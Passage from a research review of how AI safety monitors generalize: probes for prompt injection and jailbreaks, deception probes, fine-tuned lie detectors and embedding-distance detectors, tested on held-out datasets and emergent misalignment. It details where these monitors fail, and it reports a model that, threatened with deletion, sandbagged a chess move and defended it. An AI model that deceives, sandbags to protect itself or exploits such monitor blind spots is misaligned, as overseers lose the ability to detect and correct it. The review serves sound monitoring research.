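Pooling scores across datasets affects these figures. Suppose one probe gives the attacks in its held-out dataset a score of 0.3 and the harmless prompts 0.1, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4 on a different dataset. Each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly, but in the pooled scores, harmless prompts at 0.4 outrank attacks at 0.3, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. Some of the drop Fomin found may therefore come from scores that moved up or down for a whole dataset. The best alarm threshold did vary widely, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Probes also misranked prompts within some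 held-out datasets, with an AUROC as low as 0.655.

Six of the datasets have an official test set, which allows a more direct comparison. The third column below gives the accuracy of a probe trained partly on other prompts from the same source.

| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
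| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | overridden instructions, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | manipulated context, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The probe trained on every source serves as the reference for the probes trained with one source left out. The probes trained without Qualifire and without Deepset have almost the same accuracy on the missing source, 77.8% and 77.7%, but for different reasons. Failure to generalize accounts for 18.0 points of the 22.2% error rate on Qualifire, but only 2.5 points of the 22.3% on Deepset, where even a probe trained on that source makes many mistakes. The two columns use different samples, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts,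 so its small gap is uncertain.

The gap also depends on the model. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. When Fomin left it out of training, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### Dataset shortcuts

A probe can do well in cross-validation by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. Fomin trained a classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. The classifier identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

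This establishes that a probe could use the source. To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weights in the full probe with those in probes trained without one dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.06 when each of three datasets is left out in turn, its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03. Nearly all of its apparent value came from one dataset. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating malice to indicating harmlessness, or the reverse.

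Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

A feature with low retention may still be relevant to malice. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks, so a feature that correctly detects such attacks could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out. The formula would not distinguish a real sign of a rare attack from an accident of Mosscap's formatting. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama.

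The shortcuts also do not explain the drop in performance, and Fomin does not claim that they cause it. Removing all 14 from the probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. A broader intervention removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predict a prompt's source. This lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the source directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The activations that identify a source evidently overlap with those that identify an attack, which is expected when certain attacks appear in only one or two datasets.

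None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (October 2026) had more success by adding a short instruction after the user's message, just before the probe takes its measurement. One such instruction told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They trained and tested the probe with each dataset left out in turn, using 13 benchmarks and three models. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with no added text.

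| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Meaningless labels worked about as well as real ones, so most of the gain came from asking for any classification. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe now detects harmfulness itself. Averages can also hide large effects. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully changed the average AUROC by less than half a point, but it lowered the AUROC on Mosscap from 83 to 63 while improving it on other datasets. The test prompts were the same throughout, so a result on a held-out dataset reflects both the monitor and how researchers read it.

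### Changing the wording and changing the harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much larger losses in accuracy than Fomin did. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one harmless one, Alpaca, and tested it on three held-out datasets. Across seven models, accuracy on new examples from the training datasets was at least 98.8%. It fell by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The paper's text gives the range as 15 to 99 points, which omits the smaller losses on Dolly.

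Both studies tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 90.8% of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15.2% or 41.7%, depending on which malicious dataset they were trained on. Variety in the training data probably explains much of this gap, though the classifiers also differed somewhat. AdvBench was held out in both studies, so the label "held-out" alone does not indicate how large the shift was.

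Wang and colleagues then ran tests that separate wording from content. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. For two of the datasets, GPT-4o also rephrased the altered prompts without changing their meaning, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of these as harmless. The original phrasing had therefore caused most of the false alarms. Alarming words caused others. Probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

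Researchers can learn more about the cause from these tests than from swapping whole datasets. Replacing a bomb with bread changes the right answer but barely changes the wording, while rephrasing changes only the wording. The output of a probe that detects harm should change after the replacement but not after the rephrasing, and these probes mostly did the opposite. In a separate comparison, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy within the same datasets. A probe could therefore have scored well there without representing harm, which helps explain why ordinary tests had missed this problem.

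### Deception probes and lie detectors

Deception probes may transfer even worse. A 2026 experiment tested them on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets from Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The datasets cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 across 30 tests on a different dataset, which is slightly worse than guessing.

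Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging examples backwards, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing the scores would have given about 0.73 to 0.84, but nobody could know to reverse them without labeled examples of sandbagging. The role-play examples were free-form conversations and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so either the type of deception or the format could have caused the reversal. A larger model wrote all the responses, so the probes were reading small models' activations as they processed another model's deception. A monitor that reads a model's activations while that model is deceiving might transfer differently.

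Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, avoided that last problem by collecting lies that models produced themselves. They recorded what a model said when asked neutrally, then pressured it and looked for contradictions. In one setting, they told a model playing chess that its developers would delete it if its rating passed a limit. The model then chose a worse move and defended it. Other settings led models to agree with a mistaken user or to invent a reason for an answer. The 12 settings produced about 200,000 labeled examples.

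They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than the model without fine-tuning. Adding more types to the training data did not help. Detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability transferred to the chess setting, but those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

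The detectors may have learned what each setting looked like instead of how to recognize lies, or some of the settings may not contain lies. A model playing a company's spokesperson may be speaking for a character, and a model that gives a false reason for its answer may not have access to the real reason. Hopkins and colleagues take both possibilities seriously. GPT-5 reviewed the original labels using fuller information about each case and changed about 25% of them, and the researchers still find even the best labels difficult to trust. If some held-out types are not lies, a detector that failed to flag them might have been right.

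### When a new dataset exaggerates the shift

Disagreement over labels is a general problem when a different dataset is used to represent a distribution shift. Fomin tested a ProtectAI detector trained to find prompt injections. It caught every attempt to extract a password but flagged none of the plain requests for harmful help. Openly asking for bomb instructions is not prompt injection, so the detector may have worked correctly under the definition it was trained on. Scoring it against a wider definition of an attack makes this look like a failure to generalize.

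A reference model does not correct for differences in labeling rules between datasets, because it learns the new dataset's rules. Suppose two datasets contain identical prompts, but one labels political insults as attacks and the other does not. A probe trained on the first will make errors on the second that a reference model avoids. The gap between the two models will look like lost generalization, although the prompts are the same. Researchers can check for this by having the same people label a sample from every dataset by one written rule and then recomputing the gap.

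Differences in class balance can also look like shift. A monitor that catches 70% of attacks and correctly passes 95% of harmless prompts has an accuracy of 70% on a dataset made up only of attacks, 95% on one with no attacks and 82.5% on an even mixture, although its behavior is the same in all three. But class balance does not explain the whole loss. The average gap between cross-validation and the leave-one-dataset-out test was still 12.5 points when Fomin considered only datasets that mix both kinds of prompt and left out one that is 95% malicious.

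David and Fomin handled the problem by ranking every dataset's attacks against the same pool of harmless prompts. This let them compute an AUROC even for datasets with no harmless prompts, and it kept the harmless half of the comparison constant. But the attacks and the pool still come from different sources. If every attack in a dataset is the output of a software tool and nothing in the pool is, a probe could separate them by format alone. Harmless tool outputs in the same format would be a better comparison for that dataset.

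A change of format can exaggerate the shift when the claim is not about format. If a company's monitor will only read chat messages, a failure on multiple-choice questions has little bearing on whether it will work. A failure on an unfamiliar format matters much more for an agent that has to read spreadsheets and log files.

### When a new name hides an old source

Two datasets can have different names and almost the same content. Gandalf and Mosscap both contain attempts to make a model reveal a password, and in Fomin's version they use an identical system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message). If Fomin had treated Gandalf, which has only 114 examples, as a separate dataset, the training data for the Gandalf test would have included about 10,000 attempts to get the same password. Fomin merged the two, so the leave-one-out results cover 17 datasets instead of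 18.

Less obvious overlap can matter as much. AdvBench and HarmBench are separate collections of harmful requests, but their prompts lie close together in the model's activations. When Fomin left one at a time out of the probe's training data, average accuracy on them was 71.1%. When both were left out, it fell to 44.6%, because training on either one had helped the probe on the other. The same test on jailbreaks and on injections changed accuracy by only about one point, so researchers can't assume in advance that related datasets will help each other.

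Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset. These duplicated prompts were all harmless, and many were common instructions or email headers. When one dataset is held out for testing, copies of its prompts can remain in the training data, which makes the test on harmless prompts easier than it appears.

Sources with no text in common can still share a condition that lets the wrong rule pass. Suppose the company with the coding assistant collects conversations from 18 customers and holds out one customer at a time. If every customer's users watch the screen while the assistant works, the rule "report visible failures" passes all 18 tests. A classifier that identifies the customer with 96.6% accuracy would not reveal the problem, because its accuracy measures how recognizable the sources are, not whether they distinguish this rule from the right one.

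### Dividing the data by a theory

Two studies from the second half of 2026 choose their test data using explicit criteria for what should change and what should stay the same. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers held out a further benchmark, which they never showed the agents.

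Chen and colleagues required the held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism of failure as the others but come from a different distribution. For example, a model may lie because someone pressures it or because it was instructed to. Both are deception, but they consider the mechanisms different. A method that fixes the first won't necessarily fix the second, so testing it on the second would not fairly test whether the fix generalizes. They therefore kept the mechanism the same and varied the scenario, domain or format.

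| Failure | Benchmarks the agents worked on | Held-out benchmark | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | text-adventure games and a test of instrumental goals | other games from the same collection | scenario |
| Privacy violation | three benchmarks on sharing personal information | cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | scenario |
| Hallucination | checking claims against source documents | spotting inconsistencies in summaries | domain |
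| Prompt injection | attacks on text tasks and attacks from an online game | attacks on an agent that uses tools | domain and format |

For all ten failures, the method with the best score on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize. Chen and colleagues later used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it was no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. They therefore tested those methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents new situations and questions the model over several turns. In almost every case, the chosen methods also reduced the failures in Petri.

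This design defines "out of distribution" much more precisely, and critics can dispute the definition case by case. It depends on correctly judging whether two benchmarks share a mechanism. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark to check that it produced the intended behavior, but this does not show that the behavior has the same cause in both. For instance, the held-out test for reward hacking uses the same collection of games as the tests for power seeking, and a model might behave badly in all of these tests for the same reasons. The design also supports only narrow claims. A fix that passes the held-out deception test may do nothing about lies told on instruction, because the researchers deliberately excluded them.

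In November, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, took a different approach to emergent misalignment. By their definition, misbehavior is emergent only if both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. A model trained on insecure code that then writes malware may simply be doing more of what it learned. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviors, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. GPT-5 assigned each item to one of 15 categories, such as health, code, finance or "other", and the researchers reviewed every assignment by hand. For a model fine-tuned on dataset D, the items that remain for behavior b are

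E_b,D = {x in E_b : dom(x) ≠ dom(D)},

where E_b is the full set of items for that behavior and dom gives the category. If fewer than 100 items remain, the benchmark drops the behavior for that dataset.

The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured how much each behavior increased. Since some behaviors were already common, they divided the increase by the room left for it to grow:

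Δ_b = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 60% to 68% gives 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The control models showed almost no increase, so neither fine-tuning on those topics nor the wording of the test prompts can explain the misbehavior. Most tests on held-out datasets lack this kind of manipulation check.

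The choice of test questions had a large effect on the results. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on eight questions from the original research by Betley and colleagues, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on EMERGE's scale. Two fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they were furthest apart. Some of the increases may reflect lost ability, since the model with the largest average increase, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests.

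The share of test items that the exclusion rule removes depends on the training data. The rule keeps 99.9% of the items for a model trained on bad career advice, but only 49.8% for one trained to hallucinate, because the hallucination examples cover almost every category and a single example is enough to exclude a whole category. The rule also never excludes items labeled "other", which include every item about abuse, discrimination and hostility to humans, about 38% of the benchmark. One of the fine-tuning datasets trains a generally malicious persona, and nearly a third of its examples are also labeled "other". Some of these examples could closely resemble test items about abuse, and the rule would still keep those items.

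Subject categories are useful for deciding whether misbehavior has spread beyond its original topic, but they would be the wrong way to test the coding assistant. All of the assistant's training data is about code, and so is the overnight run that exposes its faulty rule. The exclusion rule would therefore remove that run and keep questions about cooking and tax. The shared mechanism requirement would allow the overnight run as a new scenario, but only if someone had already thought of concealed failures as a mechanism worth testing.

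## Embedding distance from the training data

A researcher can compute how far each prompt lies from the training data instead of relying on length or source. An encoder turns every text into an embedding, and a formula compares a new prompt's embedding with those of the training prompts. This gives each prompt its own score, whereas a divergence gives one score for a whole dataset.

### From a prompt to a distance

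The encoder can be a separate embedding model or the language model under test, whose activations then serve as embeddings. A language model has activations for every token at every layer, so the researcher has to pick a layer and reduce the tokens to one list of numbers, usually by taking the last token or averaging over all of them. Averaging can hide differences between texts. If the two tokens of a familiar text have the values 0 and 0, and those of a strange text have 5 and −5, both texts average 0. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes another way to combine tokens, gives a similar toy example.

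Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the choice of layer and tokens can matter a great deal. They fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data and measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay along the main directions in which the training prompts varied. They then tested how well this overlap predicted how similarly fine-tuning would shift the activations of test and training prompts. The overlap explained 84% of the variation in that similarity with the last token at layer 32, but only 25% with averaged tokens and 26% with the last token at layer 64.

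Write z for the embedding of the new prompt and μ for the centroid, which is the average embedding of the n training prompts:

μ = (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n.

Three formulas for the distance from z to μ are common:

- **Cosine distance** is 1 − (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖). It depends only on the angle between z and μ, not on how long they are.
- **Euclidean distance** is ‖z − μ‖, the length of the straight line between them.
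- **Mahalanobis distance** is √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings. It gives more weight to a displacement in a direction where the training embeddings vary little.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the centroid is (10, 0). The training embeddings have a standard deviation of 5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. If the new prompt has coordinates (z₁, z₂), its Mahalanobis distance is the square root of ((z₁ − 10) / 5)² + z₂². The largest value in each column is in bold.

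| Prompt | Embedding | Cosine | Euclidean | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (22, 0) | 0 | **12** | 2.4 |
| B | (10, 4) | 0.07 | 4 | **4** |
| C | (1, 2) | **0.55** | 9.2 | 2.7 |

Whether prompt A or prompt B is farther from the training data depends on the distance formula. By Euclidean distance, A is three times as far as B. By Mahalanobis distance, B is farther, because the training embeddings vary widely in the direction of A. By cosine distance, A's distance from the training data is zero.

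*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter that computes an input's Mahalanobis distance to two centroids, one for the filter's safe training examples and one for its unsafe ones. If the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, the filter labels the input out-of-distribution. With a different distance formula, the filter could give prompts A and B opposite labels.

### Predicting where misbehavior will spread

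The strongest evidence for distance as a proxy comes from research on emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked whether distance could predict which prompts would draw harmful responses after fine-tuning. They proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of user conversations. They kept the 822 to which a small model, instructed to be evil, gave a clearly harmful response.
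2. Before any fine-tuning, they ran each model on these prompts and on the training prompts, and computed each test prompt's cosine distance from the training centroid.
3. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.
4. They ran the fine-tuned model on the 822 prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored each response for evilness from 0 to 100.
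5. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20, and correlated distance with the average score in each bin.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the Spearman correlation averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse responses. The average was only −0.07 when the models answered the same prompts before fine-tuning. The correlation therefore came from the fine-tuning, not the prompts themselves.

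Li, Dai and colleagues also tested whether distance predicts misbehavior not caused by fine-tuning. They made four models misbehave either by instructing them to be evil or by placing eight examples of evil responses in the prompt. They used all 2,000 prompts for this comparison.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
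| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Only fine-tuning gave a strong negative correlation in all four models, which is good discriminant evidence. But in Olmo, the correlation with distance from the insecure code was as strong when the model was instructed to be evil as it was after training on that code. For this model, distance may partly reflect something about the prompts that makes evil responses easier to give.

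### Layers, bins and open-ended prompts

The figure of −0.73 comes from the layer with the strongest correlation, which the researchers picked separately for each setting. Picking the best layer after seeing the results makes the relation look stronger, although it does not depend on one layer, since the correlation was also negative at many others. Someone forecasting the behavior of a new model has to fix the layer in advance, and in the comparison above the chosen layer ranged from 20 to 39.

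The choice of distance formula can change the sign of the correlation between distance and evilness. For Gemma-3 trained on insecure code, the correlation was negative with cosine distance and positive with Euclidean distance. The activations all pointed in nearly the same direction but differed greatly in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured length (the two correlated at 0.99), and longer activations came with more evil responses. For Gemma-3 trained on bad medical advice, both formulas gave a negative correlation. A researcher using only Euclidean distance would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about how distance relates to evilness in two versions of the same model.

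Averaging scores in bins of 20 prompts also strengthens the correlation, because it removes much of the variation between prompts. If evilness falls linearly with distance and each prompt adds independent random variation, a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts would be enough to produce −0.73 across averages of 20. The result therefore supports forecasts for groups of prompts much better than forecasts for a single prompt. Zhang and colleagues did predict scores for single prompts from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation, but they fitted a model to many features of the activations instead of using one distance.

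A prompt's open-endedness is a possible confound. A request for a poem leaves more room for an evil response than a request to translate a sentence into French. Li, Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how much freedom each prompt gives. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, which account for eight of the 12 settings, more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data. In those settings, distance may have predicted evilness partly because it was correlated with open-endedness. For insecure code there was no such tendency, and the correlations in the table above are still strong, so open-endedness can't explain the whole effect.

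The evilness scores are uncertain. When the researchers scored 200 responses by hand, their scores correlated only 0.60 with the judge's. They consider this reliable enough, and two other language models agreed with the judge about equally well. Random errors by the judge would make the relation look weaker than it is, while a systematic error, such as giving higher scores to anything that sounds like advice, could make it look stronger. A single evilness score also combines different behaviors, which Domingues and colleagues found can vary widely between models with the same overall rate.

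### Small changes to a prompt

Distance worked much less well when Li, Dai and colleagues changed the wording of a question but not its meaning. They paraphrased eight questions from the original research on emergent misalignment or appended random tokens to them. These changes had large effects on behavior. When only the appended tokens differed, the average spread in the evilness of answers to the same question ranged from 51.5 to 74.1 points out of 100 across four models.

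They then compared distance with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's behavior. Let xᵢ be the original model's activation for prompt i, averaged over the response, and let yᵢ be the fine-tuned model's evilness score on that prompt. The fitted direction is the vector v that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ ((xᵢ − μ) · v − yᵢ)² + α‖v‖²,

where Σᵢ is a sum over the 822 prompts and α penalizes large values of v to limit overfitting. The prediction for a new prompt with activation x is (x − μ) · v. A good distance would have a correlation near −1 with evilness, and a good direction a correlation near +1.

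| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | tokens appended | −0.06 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | tokens appended | −0.10 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | tokens appended | −0.12 | +0.75 |
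| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.33 |

The appended tokens alone accounted for 31% to 64% of the variance in the models' activations, so different versions of a question were far enough apart for a distance measure to separate them. But distance did not distinguish the changes that affected behavior from those that did not.

A distance also has no sign. In the two-dimensional example, the points (10, 4) and (10, −4) are equally far from the centroid by all three formulas. If v is (0, 10), the fitted direction predicts +40 for the first and −40 for the second, relative to the centroid, and its prediction does not depend on the first coordinate. But fitting v requires the evilness scores of a model that has already undergone the harmful training. Distance requires only the original model and the training prompts, so it can provide a forecast before the training takes place.

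The format of the training data also affects misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a question about blood donation became a function to complete, and rewrote insecure code as advice. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences. On average, data in code format caused 52.5% less misalignment, in relative terms, than the same content as advice.

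This result partly supports distance as a proxy, because the code-format data lie farther from ordinary chat questions in the model's activations and had less effect on the answers to those questions. But the result also means a distance computed for "bad medical advice" applies only to one way of writing it. A company that measured the distance on advice data and then trained on code could badly misjudge how far the effect would spread.

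### What a feature distance measures

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) makes a more general objection to distance. Many detectors compute distance using a trained classifier's features, which are its activations just before the output. This distance measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training. It doesn't establish whether the input comes from a different distribution, because a classifier has no reason to learn features that its task doesn't need.

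They illustrate this with a small image classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Dogs are new to it, but its training never required it to tell cats from dogs, and the two overlap almost entirely in its features. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

To find out how much of the error any better distance could remove, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and new images. No ordinary detector has this information. They then split the error of Mahalanobis distance into parts:

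- **Indistinguishable features.** If even the oracle can't separate some images, the features lack the necessary information. This error is 1 minus the oracle's AUROC.
- **Irrelevant features.** The features may contain the information along with much that is useless for this comparison. To measure this error, the researchers recomputed the distance on the principal components that worked best for the new images. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. The gain in AUROC is the error due to irrelevant features.

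Suppose Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, using only the best set of components raises it to 0.86, and the oracle reaches 0.90. Of the 0.25 error, 0.10 is due to indistinguishable features and 0.11 to irrelevant ones, which leaves 0.04 unexplained. In the actual experiments with four larger image classifiers, using only the relevant components improved the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the components that worked best for one set of new images made detection worse on others, so a researcher who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose the right ones in advance.

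These experiments used images, and a language model's activations contain far more information than those of a three-category classifier. But many safety monitors are classifiers, and Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in theirs. In the activations of one monitor, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. New kinds of failure near this line, such as extreme sycophancy, also looked familiar, and adding a distance score helped least with them. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had collapsed distinctions irrelevant to its training data.

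Combining the monitor's score with Mahalanobis distance in a weighted sum raised the average share of new failures caught from 38.8% to 44.8% for the monitor built on Gemma 2 9B. The combined score also flagged 98.4% of the harmless conversations in Swahili but caught only 1.8% of the insecure code. The distance responded strongly to a harmless change of language and hardly at all to a harmful change in the code. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used for the distance cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught. Developers can therefore use a few examples to prevent false alarms from a harmless kind of novelty once they know about it.

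Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested more directly whether distance can detect when a model switches to a different rule. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained another. They computed the Mahalanobis distance from easy prompts with names from the first group, and tested it on harder prompts with different names from both groups. The average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B.

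The averages hide large differences between tasks. Across all the detectors tried on Llama, the mean AUROC was at least 0.89 on each arithmetic task but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty shortcut for both of the latter tasks. The distance also worked slightly better when the shortcut gave the right answer (0.828 for Mistral) than when it gave a wrong one (0.790). The distance evidently detected the context that triggers the shortcut, whether or not the shortcut caused an error.

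### The few directions that carry over

If most directions in the activations are irrelevant, a small set might be enough for a monitor to work on new data. In an ICML workshop paper, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on two insider trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset.

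They computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the probe's performance on the new data, and stopped when no addition helped. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone. On average, this selected 15 components for reporting insider trades, 8 for confirming or denying them, and 14 for sandbagging. Because the selection uses labeled examples of the new deception, the result is an upper limit on what selecting components this way can achieve. The researchers therefore also tried a method that needs no such labels. They had a language model describe what each component represents and kept the 19 that it rated most likely to generalize.

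| Probe | Reporting insider trades | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new data itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the remaining dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. On the two datasets in the table, selected components closed most of the gap to a probe trained on the new data. Choosing the same number of components by activation variance did far worse. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. One component that helped on both datasets separated answers that deny or deflect from answers that give details.

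This study used one model and one training dataset, and it tested probes rather than distances. But its result suggests why a general distance may fail. Directions with high variance tend to dominate Euclidean distance, and Mahalanobis distance rescales all directions so that they count equally. Neither gives special weight to the dozen or so directions that carry information about deception.

The relevant direction can also depend on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted the direction associated with misalignment from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction instead lowered the rate to 1.3%.

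Giving more weight to the directions that matter for the new data can improve predictions dramatically. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes trained on different kinds of true and false statements. If a probe has the weights w_A and a probe trained on the new data has the weights w_B, their similarity is

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

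where Σ is now the covariance of the new data. Directions along which the new data barely vary hardly count. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports the same pattern in other models and subjects, and proves why it holds. Under fairly mild assumptions, the similarity and the AUROC both depend on how well the first probe separates the two classes in the new data, and they rise together in a nearly straight line. So the 98% is largely a mathematical consequence of measuring the same thing in two ways. Computing the similarity also requires labeled examples from the new data, and someone who has those can test the probe on them directly.

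### Where distance is a valid proxy

The evidence supports using embedding distance for a fairly specific purpose, forecasting how strongly the effects of narrow fine-tuning will reach groups of prompts on different subjects. Researchers should choose the encoder, layer and formula before seeing the results, and check that distance isn't just a proxy for open-endedness. Good behavior may also weaken with distance from the examples used to train it, but that needs a separate test because all 12 settings in the main study used harmful training data.

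The forecast is less likely to work for a model's full safety training, which covers many subjects. If half the training conversations are about code and half are about medicine, their centroid lies between the two, and a conversation about code or medicine may be farther from it than one about a subject absent from the training data. A researcher could instead measure the distance to the nearest group of training examples, but the correlation of −0.73 came from using a single centroid on narrow data.

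A large distance can also be a reason to inspect an input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends reading such scores as signals of familiarity, not as confidence in the response. On this reading, flagging the Swahili conversations is correct because they are unfamiliar. It becomes an error only if someone takes the flag to mean that they are unsafe.

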